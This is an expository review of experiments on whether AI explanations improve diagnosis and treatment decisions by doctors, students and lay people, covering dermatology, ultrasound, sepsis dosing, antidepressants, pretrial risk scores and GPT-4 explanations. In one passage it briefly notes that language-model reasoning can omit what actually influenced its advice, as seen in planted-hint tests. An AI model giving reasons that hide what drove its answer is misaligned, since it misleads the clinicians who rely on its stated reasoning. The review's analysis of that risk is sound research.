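Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report on the study, that clinicians performed best with only the model's prediction. They did on average, but the 8-point difference between the diagnosis alone and the text was not statistically significant. The 153 physicians were split across four kinds of support and two orders, with only about 19 per combination, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

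Physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the bad advice, and describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". The lead author, Orson Xu, told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

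This account is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy is weak evidence for it. They got nearly nine images in ten wrong on their first attempt, so bad advice could rarely make their accuracy worse. Suppose a physician first writes "psoriasis" for a patient with Lyme disease, then changes her answer to "eczema" because the AI wrongly suggests it. She has followed bad advice, but her accuracy is unchanged because both answers are wrong. Lay people started at about 70% accuracy on a question with two possible answers, so following bad advice usually did lower their accuracy.

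The medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they got images right only when the AI was right. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, physicians were 6.7 points less likely than students to be deferential, and participants who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely than those who knew less.

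But this measure also depends on skill as well as deference. A participant who ignores the AI but can't diagnose the two or three images it got wrong still counts as deferential. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential lay people were less accurate than the others before they saw the AI (65.8% against 72.5%). People who can diagnose an image that the AI got wrong will also tend to score higher at the start. Xu told Zewe that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it. That may be right, but the definition of deference would produce some of this pattern even if it weren't.

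By the standard of appropriate reliance, the physicians' main failing was to underuse the AI. With the AI, they put the right disease first about a third of the time, although the AI was right on roughly four images in five. Their gain was larger when all three of their diagnoses were counted, which suggests that many added the AI's suggestion lower on the list instead of moving it to the top. That is a reasonable way to treat an unfamiliar program, and a patient might still benefit if the second or third diagnosis led to the right test.

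The text's one benefit for physicians was a closer match between their confidence and their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 among physicians who read the text, but only 0.08 without AI. Doctors whose confidence matches their accuracy can better decide which patients to refer to a specialist.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Whether the AI's suggestion came before or after the person's own judgment made no measurable difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians. The order had more effect on deference. Among physicians who read the text, deference to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when its suggestion came first. Among lay people, it was about 8 points higher on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

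Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Average accuracy was the same either way, so the case for this depends on how much a hospital values catching the AI's errors. Humans did best relative to the AI on images with atypical signs or unexpected features, and the AI did best on subtle cases. A doctor who forms her own view first is more likely to notice atypical signs, and the AI most needs correcting on images that have them.

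The AI's accuracy also affects which patients benefit. With AI, the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin narrowed from 3.3 to 1.7 points for lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 for physicians, although neither change was statistically clear. In an earlier experiment by Groh and others, which Xu and colleagues cite, the gap for physicians narrowed with an AI that was right 84% of the time and widened with one that was right 47% of the time.

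### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

GPT-4V's text had no connection to how the classifier reached its output, and the heat maps showed where the classifier had responded but not which features it had used. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tried to address this by building a classifier around the features that dermatologists look for.

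Fourteen dermatologists examined 3,611 magnified images of moles and melanomas and marked features such as grey patterns, thick branching lines and black dots near the edge. The researchers trained a network to detect each feature, and the system diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. Its explanation named the features and outlined them on the image. Because the system used a fixed rule to get from the detected features to the diagnosis, the explanation described a real step in the decision. The system was about as accurate as an ordinary network (81% against 80%).

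To compare the system's reasons with clinicians' reasons, the researchers used the Sørensen-Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × (features both chose) / (features one chose + features the other chose).

If a dermatologist names three features and the system names two, and they share one, the overlap is 2 × 1 / 5, or 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27 between a clinician and the system, and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image. The system's reasons therefore overlapped with a clinician's about as much as a colleague's did, though that overlap was rather small.

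The researchers then asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that a clinician identifies correctly. It was 66.2% when clinicians worked alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added. The first increase was clearly real, but the second could have been chance (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

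Compared with AI advice alone, adding explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI's by 18%. It also slightly increased how often they agreed with the AI, from 77.1% of cases to 79.5%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though not statistically significantly. Clinicians who gain confidence without clearly gaining accuracy may be worse judges of their own decisions, although the paper's title presents greater trust and confidence as an improvement.

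The clinicians' trust also varied little with the AI's certainty. In the explanation phase, the system indicated whether it was confident or uncertain, and average trust was practically the same in both cases (6.95 and 6.96). Trust depended far more on whether the clinician agreed with the AI's diagnosis. Over the two phases with AI, it averaged 7.55 when she agreed and 4.80 when she didn't.

### A second trial with shorter explanations

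A year later, the same research group got a more favourable result in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, eight of melanomas and eight of nevi, first with the AI's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013).

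The gain is small, less than half an image out of 16 for the average dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 51 who took part through a webcam, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, it rose by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant in such a small group.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this trial found a benefit when the 2024 one did not:

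- The new classifier was more accurate (86.5% instead of 81%).
- Dermatologists only had to diagnose, whereas in 2024 they also rated their confidence and trust.
- The system showed only the explanation it was most confident of. In 2024 it showed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones, which may have confused people.

The last of these fits the apartment-price experiments, in which people who saw more of the model's workings did worse. But the trial changed all three at once, so it can't show which mattered.

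The researchers made the classifier more accurate by training it on images that nobody had marked up. To do this, they gave the network one output for the diagnosis and another for the features, so the diagnosis no longer followed from the features by a fixed rule. The explanations that improved accuracy were therefore less closely tied to the decision than the ones that hadn't. This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation needn't be faithful to help.

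Practice could also have produced some of the gain, because the dermatologists always saw the images with AI-only advice first and with explanations second. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but that research was on radiology. The 2024 trial used the same fixed order and found no clear gain, so a second look doesn't guarantee an improvement. Showing half the dermatologists the explanations first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the explanations.

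The eye-tracking recorded fixations, which are brief pauses of the eye on one spot. With AI advice alone, dermatologists averaged 14 fixations when they agreed with the AI and 20 when they disagreed. With explanations, they averaged 17 and 23. They evidently didn't ignore the explanations, whereas many lay participants in other experiments did. They also looked more closely at the cases where they disagreed with the AI, which are the ones most worth checking. But fixations can't show what a dermatologist was thinking, and difficult images may have caused both the extra fixations and the disagreement.

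### Sonographers and unfamiliar explanations

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, studied a type of explanation that did not match how clinicians usually work. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. Each judged 65 images without AI, then with the AI's estimate, and then with an explanation as well, with at least a day between stages.

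The AI compared parts of each scan with parts of scans it had seen in training. Its explanation showed sonographers up to four of these matches, with heat maps marking the areas that looked alike. The researchers had simplified the model so that four matches accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, instead of 42%.

The sonographers' average error fell from 23.5 days without AI to 15.7 days with the AI's estimate. With explanations it was 14.3 days, but the further improvement was not statistically significant. The AI alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the sonographers would have done better by copying its estimates.

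The effect of explanations varied widely between participants. Error fell for six of them, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One who improved by 7.1 days said that seeing where the model was looking had helped her trust and understand it. One whose error grew by 4.4 days lost interest in the algorithm and stopped looking at its estimates. Another participant found the matches confusing because they often showed a different part of the head from the test image.

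Nicolson and colleagues found that none of participants' age, experience or earlier views of AI predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were mostly those who had improved (a correlation of 0.74). This is unusual, because people's opinions of an explanation often don't match its effect on them. The study had ten participants, so the result needs repeating before a hospital could let staff decide for themselves whether to switch explanations on.

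Ten people are also too few to show that explanations have no effect. The researchers compared the two stages as if each had different participants. A test on the ten published individual changes is more suitable and gives a similar result (p of about 0.35). Its 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days, so the data are compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

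The study also offers a way to measure appropriate reliance when the answer is a number, which weight of advice can't do. A participant relies on the AI if her second estimate is closer to the AI's than her first was. She should rely on it if the AI's estimate is closer to the truth than her first one. Suppose she estimates that a fetus is 180 days old and the AI estimates 190. If the true age is 200 days, moving towards the AI's estimate is appropriate, but if it is 175 days, moving towards it is overreliance. The measure doesn't account for whether she moved the right distance.

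By this measure, participants relied on the AI appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, not a significant difference. With explanations, they underused the AI about twice as often as they overused it. Like the physicians in the skin study, they lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

Explanations didn't increase participants' trust either. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly, from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance. By the end of the study, participants were also less comfortable with using such software in their own practice (3.5, down from 4.3 at the start). Their confidence in their own estimates rose a little at each stage, though by the third stage they had also had more practice.

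### What explains the different results

These studies look more alike once the effect of the explanation is separated from the effect of the AI's advice.

| Readers | Explanation | Change from AI-only advice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people (Xu and colleagues) | Written text | +2.9 points | No |
| Primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | Written text | −8.1 points | No |
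| Clinicians (Chanda and colleagues, 2024) | All detected features | +0.9 points | No |
| Dermatologists (Chanda and colleagues, 2025) | Most confident explanation only | +2.8 points | Yes |
| Sonographers (Nicolson and colleagues) | Similar parts of other scans | 1.4 days closer | No |

The AI's answer produced most of the gain over working alone, as it did in Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles. It accounted for 6.1 of the 7.0 points in the 2024 melanoma trial and 7.8 of the 9.2 days in the ultrasound study. The explanation may not have produced all of the remaining 0.9 points in the melanoma trial, because clinicians in the third phase also learned how certain the system was.

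How researchers assign participants to conditions matters more than how many they recruit. The 2025 melanoma trial had half as many participants as the skin study had physicians, but each dermatologist worked both with and without explanations. Differences in skill between dermatologists therefore cancelled out, and the trial could detect a gain of 2.8 points. In the skin study, each physician saw only one kind of support, so chance differences between the groups could hide an effect several times larger. The drawback of having everyone work under both conditions is that, if the order is fixed, practice can improve results in the later condition.

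Expertise also affected the results, but the studies measured it differently. In the 2024 melanoma trial, clinicians who regularly used dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used it were the most accurate group when given AI advice without explanations, and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. The 2025 trial measured expertise by years as a dermatologist and found no link. Someone can practise for 20 years without often using a dermatoscope, so experience with the task may matter more than seniority.

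On that view, several of the "experts" in these studies were not experts at their assigned task. Primary care physicians who were right 11.5% of the time had little knowledge to check an explanation against. Sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring its head, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that nobody is trained to do it by eye. They also cite X-ray research by Gaube and others in which explanations helped doctors who were not specialists in the task but did not significantly help the specialists. The 2024 melanoma trial found the opposite pattern. This may be because specialists have little to learn from easy explanations and beginners can't check difficult ones.

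Familiar clinical terms aren't enough to let every reader judge a diagnosis either. The dermatologists' explanations and GPT-4V's text both described recognised signs of melanoma. A dermatologist who reads "grey patterns" can look at the outlined area, decide whether they are there and judge how much they matter. A lay person who reads that a mole is asymmetrical can see that it is, but doesn't know how often harmless moles look the same, so she can't judge how strongly the asymmetry supports the diagnosis.

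These experiments don't show how explanations would work in a clinic. The readers saw images without a medical history or a patient to examine. Half the lesions in the melanoma task for lay people and in the 2025 dermatologists' trial were cancers, whereas most moles a dermatologist sees are plainly benign. Many of the moles an AI flagged in a clinic would be harmless, so a dermatologist would often have to decide whether to overrule it. An explanation that made her slightly more likely to agree with the AI could then lead to unnecessary biopsies, even if it raised her accuracy in a trial with equal numbers of melanomas and benign moles.

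## Experiments on treatment choice and risk prediction

Doctors can check a diagnosis of a mole with a biopsy, but no test can show whether a patient who died of sepsis would have lived on a different dose. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) add that treatment decisions have more possible answers than a diagnosis, and that doctors revise treatment as they see how the patient responds. The AI predicts an outcome, such as a 15% risk of death, or proposes an action, such as a dose, instead of giving a diagnosis. The explanation is usually a list of the patient's features, such as age and laboratory values.

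When there is no agreed right answer, some researchers compare decisions with those of an expert panel. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* counts a clinician's insulin dose as agreeing with the panel's if both change in the same direction and the clinician's dose is within 20% of the panel's. Other researchers measure only how much the advice changed people's decisions. Experts who disagree about the best dose may still agree about which doses are dangerous. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used six simulated sepsis patients, and doctors in a pilot showed 93% agreement with the researchers' ratings of safe and unsafe advice.

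### Antidepressants and bad advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw five cases without AI, eight with a good recommendation and four with a bad one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and attributed each to a different model, so that the clinicians could not form a view of any one model's accuracy.

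Five academic specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score for a case was the specialists' most common rating of the drug she chose. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some came with a placebo explanation, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Others came with four features of the patient's history or with prescribing rules such as "favour sedating drugs for patients with insomnia". The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted to match the experiment's ratio of two good recommendations to one bad.

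| Explanation | Good advice | Bad advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Four patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without AI and 0.356 with it, so there was no augmentation. The simulated AI alone would have scored 0.667.

The best-known result is a score of 0.262 when bad advice came with a list of features, significantly lower than the 0.357 without AI. Bad advice with no explanation also lowered the score, to 0.298. The remaining difference of 0.036 could easily be chance, because the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.214 to 0.310 with the list and 0.250 to 0.345 without it). The experiment therefore shows that bad advice did harm and that a feature list did not prevent it, but not that the list made the harm worse.

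Even when the advice was bad, the screen showed clinicians good alternatives, because the researchers had changed only the top drug of the five listed. For a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for instance, the bad recommendation was venlafaxine, which guidelines advise against for such patients. Clinicians were nevertheless almost as confident in their choices with bad advice (3.62 out of 5) as with good advice (3.65).

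Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the AI's drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Clinicians who reported greater familiarity were less accurate and more confident. They also rated the AI as more useful, even though they rarely followed it.

### Intensive care doses

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour. The study used the AI Clinician, a system that learned from the records of about 17,000 intensive care patients to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis.

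Eighty-six intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients. For each patient, they had no help, other doctors' prescriptions, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the features that mattered most. Compared with the doses that doctors without help chose for the same patients, fluid doses shifted by an average of 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the AI's doses alone and 85 ml an hour when they also saw the list. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without the list. Doctors spent 79 seconds on a case with the AI's doses alone and 83 seconds when they also had the list. That difference could be chance, so they probably didn't study the list for long.

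The shifts count changes in either direction, so they show that the AI influenced doctors but not whether it improved their decisions. Doses varied more between doctors when the AI recommended a higher dose than doctors usually gave, and less when it recommended a lower one.

Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice, so Nagendran and colleagues doubt that self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations for experts. In the ultrasound study, participants' opinions did match how much their accuracy had improved. But that study had only ten participants, and doctors might judge their own accuracy better than they judge what influenced them.

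Several doctors commented that the listed features made no physiological sense. A model may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors have missed, but doctors who judge an explanation by whether it fits what they already know will reject those patterns.

Doctors also respond to dosing advice in more realistic settings. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a physical simulation in which doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their initial doses for the same patient had varied widely, so there was little consensus to judge the AI against.

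### Following part of the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician on newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they treated four patients. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what doctors usually did. Each clinician treated one patient without AI, one with only a recommendation, and one with a recommendation and a chart of the five features that contributed most. For the remaining patient, they saw five possible treatments ranked by the AI's estimate of the outcome, with colours showing how often doctors had chosen each.

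Clinicians rated the AI 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature chart than with the bare recommendation. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they had no AI. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because it included only 24 decisions per version and every clinician saw the versions in the same order.

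The recordings showed four ways of responding to the AI that the agreement rate didn't capture. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Three either followed it completely or overruled it, depending on how sure they were, and two always accepted at least part of its advice. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. One doctor accepted the AI's vasopressor but planned to start with fluids and add the drug a couple of hours later if they didn't work. Another agreed with the AI about giving fluids and was glad to let it choose the amount. The negotiators ignored the advice in half of their decisions, yet rated the AI much more useful than the other clinicians did (4.6 against 2.8).

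Negotiating is often sensible, but the usual measures of reliance miss it because they count advice as either followed or rejected. It also produces treatments that nobody has evaluated. The AI estimated the outcome of giving fluids and a vasopressor together, and that estimate may not hold if a doctor gives one now and the other later. Clinicians with AI made 36 decisions that differed from what most senior doctors had chosen without it, and only six of these fully matched the AI's recommendation.

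The feature chart also didn't explain why the AI Clinician recommended a treatment, which is what clinicians wanted to know. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the treatment with the best estimated outcome for each group. The chart showed why a patient belonged to her group, but not why that group should get fluids. One clinician wanted to know why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would be a reason to give fluids instead of vasopressors. The chart didn't explain this, and she rejected the advice.

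### Explaining risk scores to clinicians

A risk score leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor, so a better prediction doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* reports a 2025 experiment in which Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues gave clinicians written cases. A mortality score made the clinicians' prognoses more accurate but did not change their decisions about palliative care referrals or about planning future care with the patient. The scores came without explanations, and the researchers suggest testing explanations next.

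Recent studies that vary the explanation have mostly asked clinicians what they think of it. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five patients whom a model had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, participants saw feature attributions, a counterfactual and an if-then rule, in random order. Of the three, attributions did the most to raise participants' trust in the model, increase their sense of understanding it and change which features they considered important. Nearly half preferred to see several types of explanation together.

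But an expert had checked that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants never had to reject a false alarm. The study could show a hospital which display its staff would like, but not whether the display would help them spot the model's errors. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* has a similar limit because it collected ten clinicians' views on three ways of explaining whether a COVID-19 patient needed a hospital bed.

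### When a predictor is not a cause

One explanation in Brown and colleagues' study shows how a faithful explanation could suggest the wrong treatment. The concentration of oxygen the patient was being given raised her risk score more than any other feature. According to the counterfactual, her score would fall below the alarm threshold with a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less oxygen. Someone who read this as a treatment plan would turn her oxygen down.

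Both explanations may be correct about the model. Patients on extra oxygen are more likely to deteriorate because doctors give it to people whose lungs are failing, not because the oxygen harms them.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have healthy lungs and breathe ordinary air, and 18 of them (2%) deteriorate. The other 100 have failing lungs and get extra oxygen, and 20 of them (20%) deteriorate. Without the oxygen, 40 would. A model whose only input is the oxygen setting predicts a 20% risk for a patient on oxygen. The average risk is 3.8%, so SHAP gives oxygen a score of +16.2 percentage points. A counterfactual explanation would put that patient's risk on ordinary air at 2%, but taking the oxygen away would actually raise it from 20% to 40%.

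In the notation of causal inference, the model estimates

P(deterioration | no extra oxygen),

the risk among patients who happen not to be on oxygen. The doctor needs

P(deterioration | do(no extra oxygen), failing lungs),

the risk if someone withheld oxygen from a patient like hers. A real model also sees breathing rate and other signs of lung disease, which should reduce the gap between the two figures but may not close it.

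No competent doctor would turn down the oxygen, but the mistake is easier to make when changing the feature sounds like a reasonable treatment. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) asked ten clinicians to rate explanations that included the statement "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". Explanations of this type averaged 4.2 out of 5, and comments on them included "actionable guidance for patient counseling". But the 15% is how much the model's predicted risk falls when someone edits the cholesterol figure. Lowering a real patient's cholesterol with a drug might reduce her risk by more or less.

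Attribution lists can lead readers to the same mistake, though less explicitly, as with the lactate score in the earlier sepsis example. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), blood pressure adds 4 points to a patient's risk and current medications subtract 1. The list doesn't show that lowering the blood pressure would remove those 4 points, or that the medications protect the patient.

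A model that recommends treatments has to estimate their effects, and those estimates can be wrong if it learns from past decisions. Suppose doctors gave vasopressors to patients who looked sicker than their recorded measurements suggested. The model might then count deaths caused by the illness as effects of the drug. Several clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study pointed out that the AI had no information about how ill a patient looked. Eleven said they would want to examine the patient or gather more data at the bedside, for example by raising her legs or using ultrasound to see whether she would respond to fluid. Such a test addresses whether fluid would help that patient, which a list of features can't do.

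### Predicting reoffending

Some US courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Researchers can compare predictions with what released defendants later did, though nobody knows what the defendants who stayed in jail would have done.

In 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 lay people read profiles of 40 real defendants each. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. The researchers scored each estimate as

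1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant did so and 0 if not. People averaged 0.750 without the model and 0.774 when they saw its prediction, while the model alone scored 0.803. Adding a list of the features that had raised or lowered the prediction made no significant difference. Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's raised the average to 0.782.

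In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) repeated the test with 559 people and four kinds of explanation. People who saw the score alone closed 56% of the gap between unaided people and the model. Those with a full list of features closed 54%, and those with counterfactuals closed 38% or 45%, depending on the version. None of the explanations significantly improved on the score alone. One version of the counterfactuals helped people in cases where the model was wrong, but since their overall accuracy didn't rise, they probably did worse in cases where it was right.

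The evidence on calibration is mixed. Green and Chen tested whether people relied on the model more when its predictions were better. People who saw explanations did so in an experiment on loans, but those who saw them in the parallel pretrial experiment relied on the model less when its predictions were better.

This test is harsh because it scores each prediction against what happened afterwards. As with Fok and Weld's two identical loan applications, the outcome makes the difference. A 30% predicted risk of missing court scores 0.51 if the defendant misses court and 0.91 if they don't.

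Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, got a more encouraging result for one kind of explanation, feature contributions. They had 782 people predict, before and after seeing the model's answer, whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Another 561 people predicted which trees grew in an area of forest, a subject they generally knew less about. The researchers wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and calibrate their trust in it. On the more familiar task, feature contributions met more of these aims, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibration. On the less familiar task, many of the explanations met none. A later paper, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found the same advantage for feature contributions with a more complex model.

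"Familiar" here means people thought they knew more about the subject. Most people have opinions about crime, and they may find an explanation that fits those opinions easier to use even if they are no better able to check it.

People were also much more willing to accept the model's advice that a defendant was riskier when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. Green and Chen measured influence on a scale from 0 to 1, much like weight of advice. When the model rated a defendant as riskier than unaided people did, its prediction alone had an influence of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants.

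Among people who saw explanations, this gap was not statistically significant, but they still tended to estimate higher risk than the model did for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Asking people for their own estimates first reduced this second disparity more than explanations did, to 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for people who saw only the model's prediction.

Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite bias four years later. Their participants lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones, and explanations widened the difference from 0.15 points on a ten-point scale to as much as 0.59. One participant assumed the algorithm was racist and lowered its scores for Black defendants to compensate. But participants mostly could not judge how fair the model was. No explanation significantly reduced the racial gap in how often they wrongly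 predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

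## Trials of explanations written by language models

The feature chart in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study couldn't show clinicians why the AI recommended a treatment. A language model could have given them a reason in a sentence or two, and they could have questioned it. But the reason might have been wrong, or might have left out what influenced the advice, as written reasoning often did in the planted-hint tests.

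A language model can argue as smoothly for a wrong answer as for a right one. For example, a raised ST segment on a heart tracing can be a sign of a heart attack or of inflammation of the sac around the heart. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a sentence linking the raised segment to a heart attack sounds authoritative whichever is the cause. People who are unsure often hesitate or hedge, which warns the listener, but text from a language model may contain no such warning.

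In Xu and colleagues' skin study, explanations written by a language model helped lay people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Trials with doctors and medical students have produced seemingly contradictory results. Most used OpenAI models that newer models have since outperformed. In most of the trials, participants couldn't ask the model questions, so the trials tested the effect of reading fluent text, not of conversing with the model.

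### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got the most favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. Twenty-four radiologists worked without AI, and the others each saw one of three types of text written by GPT-4.

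| GPT-4's text | Radiologists | Average length | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 24 | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with reasons | 30 | 209 words | 65% (first), 80% (any) | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis, argued step by step | 23 | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points |

Step-by-step reasoning therefore beat the standard answer by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the ranked list by 9.7 (p = 0.004).

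The explanation may not account for all of this, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. For example, one patient had been blind in one eye for years and now had a mass in that eye socket and tumours in her liver. In its step-by-step answer, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread. Its list of five diagnoses didn't include melanoma, so radiologists who saw the list had worse advice as well as a different explanation.

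GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning than with the standard answer, so radiologists could have gained up to 5 percentage points by copying its answers. Spitzer and colleagues also compared only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the standard answer, but the difference was not significant. In a regression on all the cases, adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, accuracy was still higher with step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.016). The reasoning itself may therefore have helped, but probably by less than 7.2 points.

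Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped because radiologists could spot flaws in it. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists agreed with GPT-4 80.0% of the time with the list, 30.6% with the standard answer and 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning made more difference when GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasons were wrong. Radiologists then agreed with the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the standard answer. In those cases the reasoning seems to have helped because it was convincing despite its faults. These percentages come from different cases in each group, so they are only a rough guide.

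The "standard answer" averaged 63 words and often included a brief reason, so the trial is closer to a comparison of long and short explanations than to a test of explanations against AI advice alone.

The ranked list's failure is discouraging for designers who hope that showing several options will make people think harder. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. But their list also showed which diagnosis fitted best. Miller's "evaluative AI" would leave that out, so this trial didn't test it.

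GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who had its help. Radiologists found the three kinds of text about equally helpful, although they were more accurate with some than with others.

### The same advice with and without reasons

Khanna and colleagues kept the advice the same and varied only whether students saw reasons for it. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and decided which of five drugs to prescribe by dividing 100 percentage points among them. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. About half the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons. Students earned more money for putting more points on the right drug.

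GPT-4o was right in 73% of cases. On similar questions, the students scored 62% by themselves. When GPT-4o was right, they put an average of 87.4% on the right drug without explanations and 93.7% with them, a gain of 6.3 points. When it was wrong, they put 14.3% on the right drug without explanations and 9.4% with them, a loss of 4.9 points. The overall effect was a gain:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points.

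Students with explanations averaged about 71%. They would have scored 73% by putting all their points on GPT-4o's first choice every time.

The next table divides the cases by whether the student's first choice was right. The last two columns show the average percentage on the right drug after the advice.

| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
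| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped mostly by correcting students who had started out wrong, and hurt mostly by leading students to give up right answers. Wrong advice also did a lot of damage without an explanation. In the third row, students whose first choice had been the right drug put only 35.7% on it after seeing wrong advice with no reasons given.

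Khanna and colleagues account for the results with a model in which readers treat a good explanation as evidence that the advice is right. Suppose a student knows that the AI is right with probability μ, and that its errors fall evenly on the other four drugs. Her odds on the recommended drug should then become

new odds = old odds × μ / [(1 − μ) / 4].

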